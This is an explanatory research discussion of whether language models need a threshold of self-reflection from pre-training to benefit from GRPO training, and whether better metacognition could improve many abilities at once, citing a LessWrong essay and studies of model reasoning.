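The Essential AI researchers also suggest that a model needs a critical amount of self-reflection from pre-training, and that a model with more than this amount is likely to become one that reasons at length before answering. They did not test this, and they leave open the question of how reflection develops later.

Something like a threshold is plausible because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose it makes eight attempts per problem, and reflection turns 0.1% of otherwise failing attempts into successes. Then the model gets a success to learn from on about 0.8% of the problems where all eight attempts would have failed. With a 1% conversion rate the share is about 8%, and with 10% it is 57%. Each success also makes later ones more likely, so a small initial difference could grow large, with one model improving quickly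 while a slightly weaker one stalls.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve accuracy without leading a model to use the word "wait", a visible sign of reflection. Of 18 models trained from base models that didn't use the word, only one began using it. The others may have reflected without using such words, or they may not have needed to reflect.

A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to a series of checkpoints from one model's pre-training and measure how many errors the resulting models correct. If there is a threshold, this number should change sharply at some point in the series, even though the checkpoints' initial self-reflection rises smoothly. Repeating the training with several seeds for each checkpoint would help separate a real threshold from luck.

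### Could better metacognition improve many abilities at once?

The LessWrong essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* argues that weak metacognition is a large part of what separates language models from competent people. The essay uses "metacognitive skills" to mean habits such as double-checking at the right moment, keeping track of provisional conclusions, and judging how much effort a question deserves. Because these habits apply to almost any difficult task, improving them could make models better at many tasks at once.

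One proposed explanation is that models lack these skills because text rarely shows them. Writing contains plenty of grammar and a fair amount of reasoning, but little about how people manage their reasoning, which they often do automatically. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more time thinking about their own thinking. The models could do many of the same things but often didn't when it would have helped, and they repeated checks they had already made.

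If poor checking limits performance on many tasks, better checking would improve results on all of them, much as better repairs raised the total in the three-stage example. The gains should be largest where a model already has the knowledge it needs but makes errors it could catch.

There is little evidence for such a broad effect. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that suited a problem, it helped in some cases, but the essay reports that it lowered performance almost as often. The author also notes that signals of correctness inside models carry over only partly from one topic to another. In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, training models to reflect on Countdown hardly changed most of their scores on other maths problems. These results suggest that much of the skill is specific to the task.

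The author presents the idea as a hypothesis and says published studies don't help much in predicting how soon metacognition will improve. One commenter doubts the benefits would spread evenly, because current training often rewards answers that please people. Better metacognition might therefore reduce errors in code, where tests reveal them, but do much less for conversation. The author agrees that the incentive to please would remain.

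Even if many scores rose together, the cause might be general ability. To show that metacognition was responsible, researchers would need to improve how well a model checks its work while keeping its first-try accuracy the same, then look for gains on tasks left out of that training. They would also need to compare this model with one given the same number of attempts but without the improved checking.
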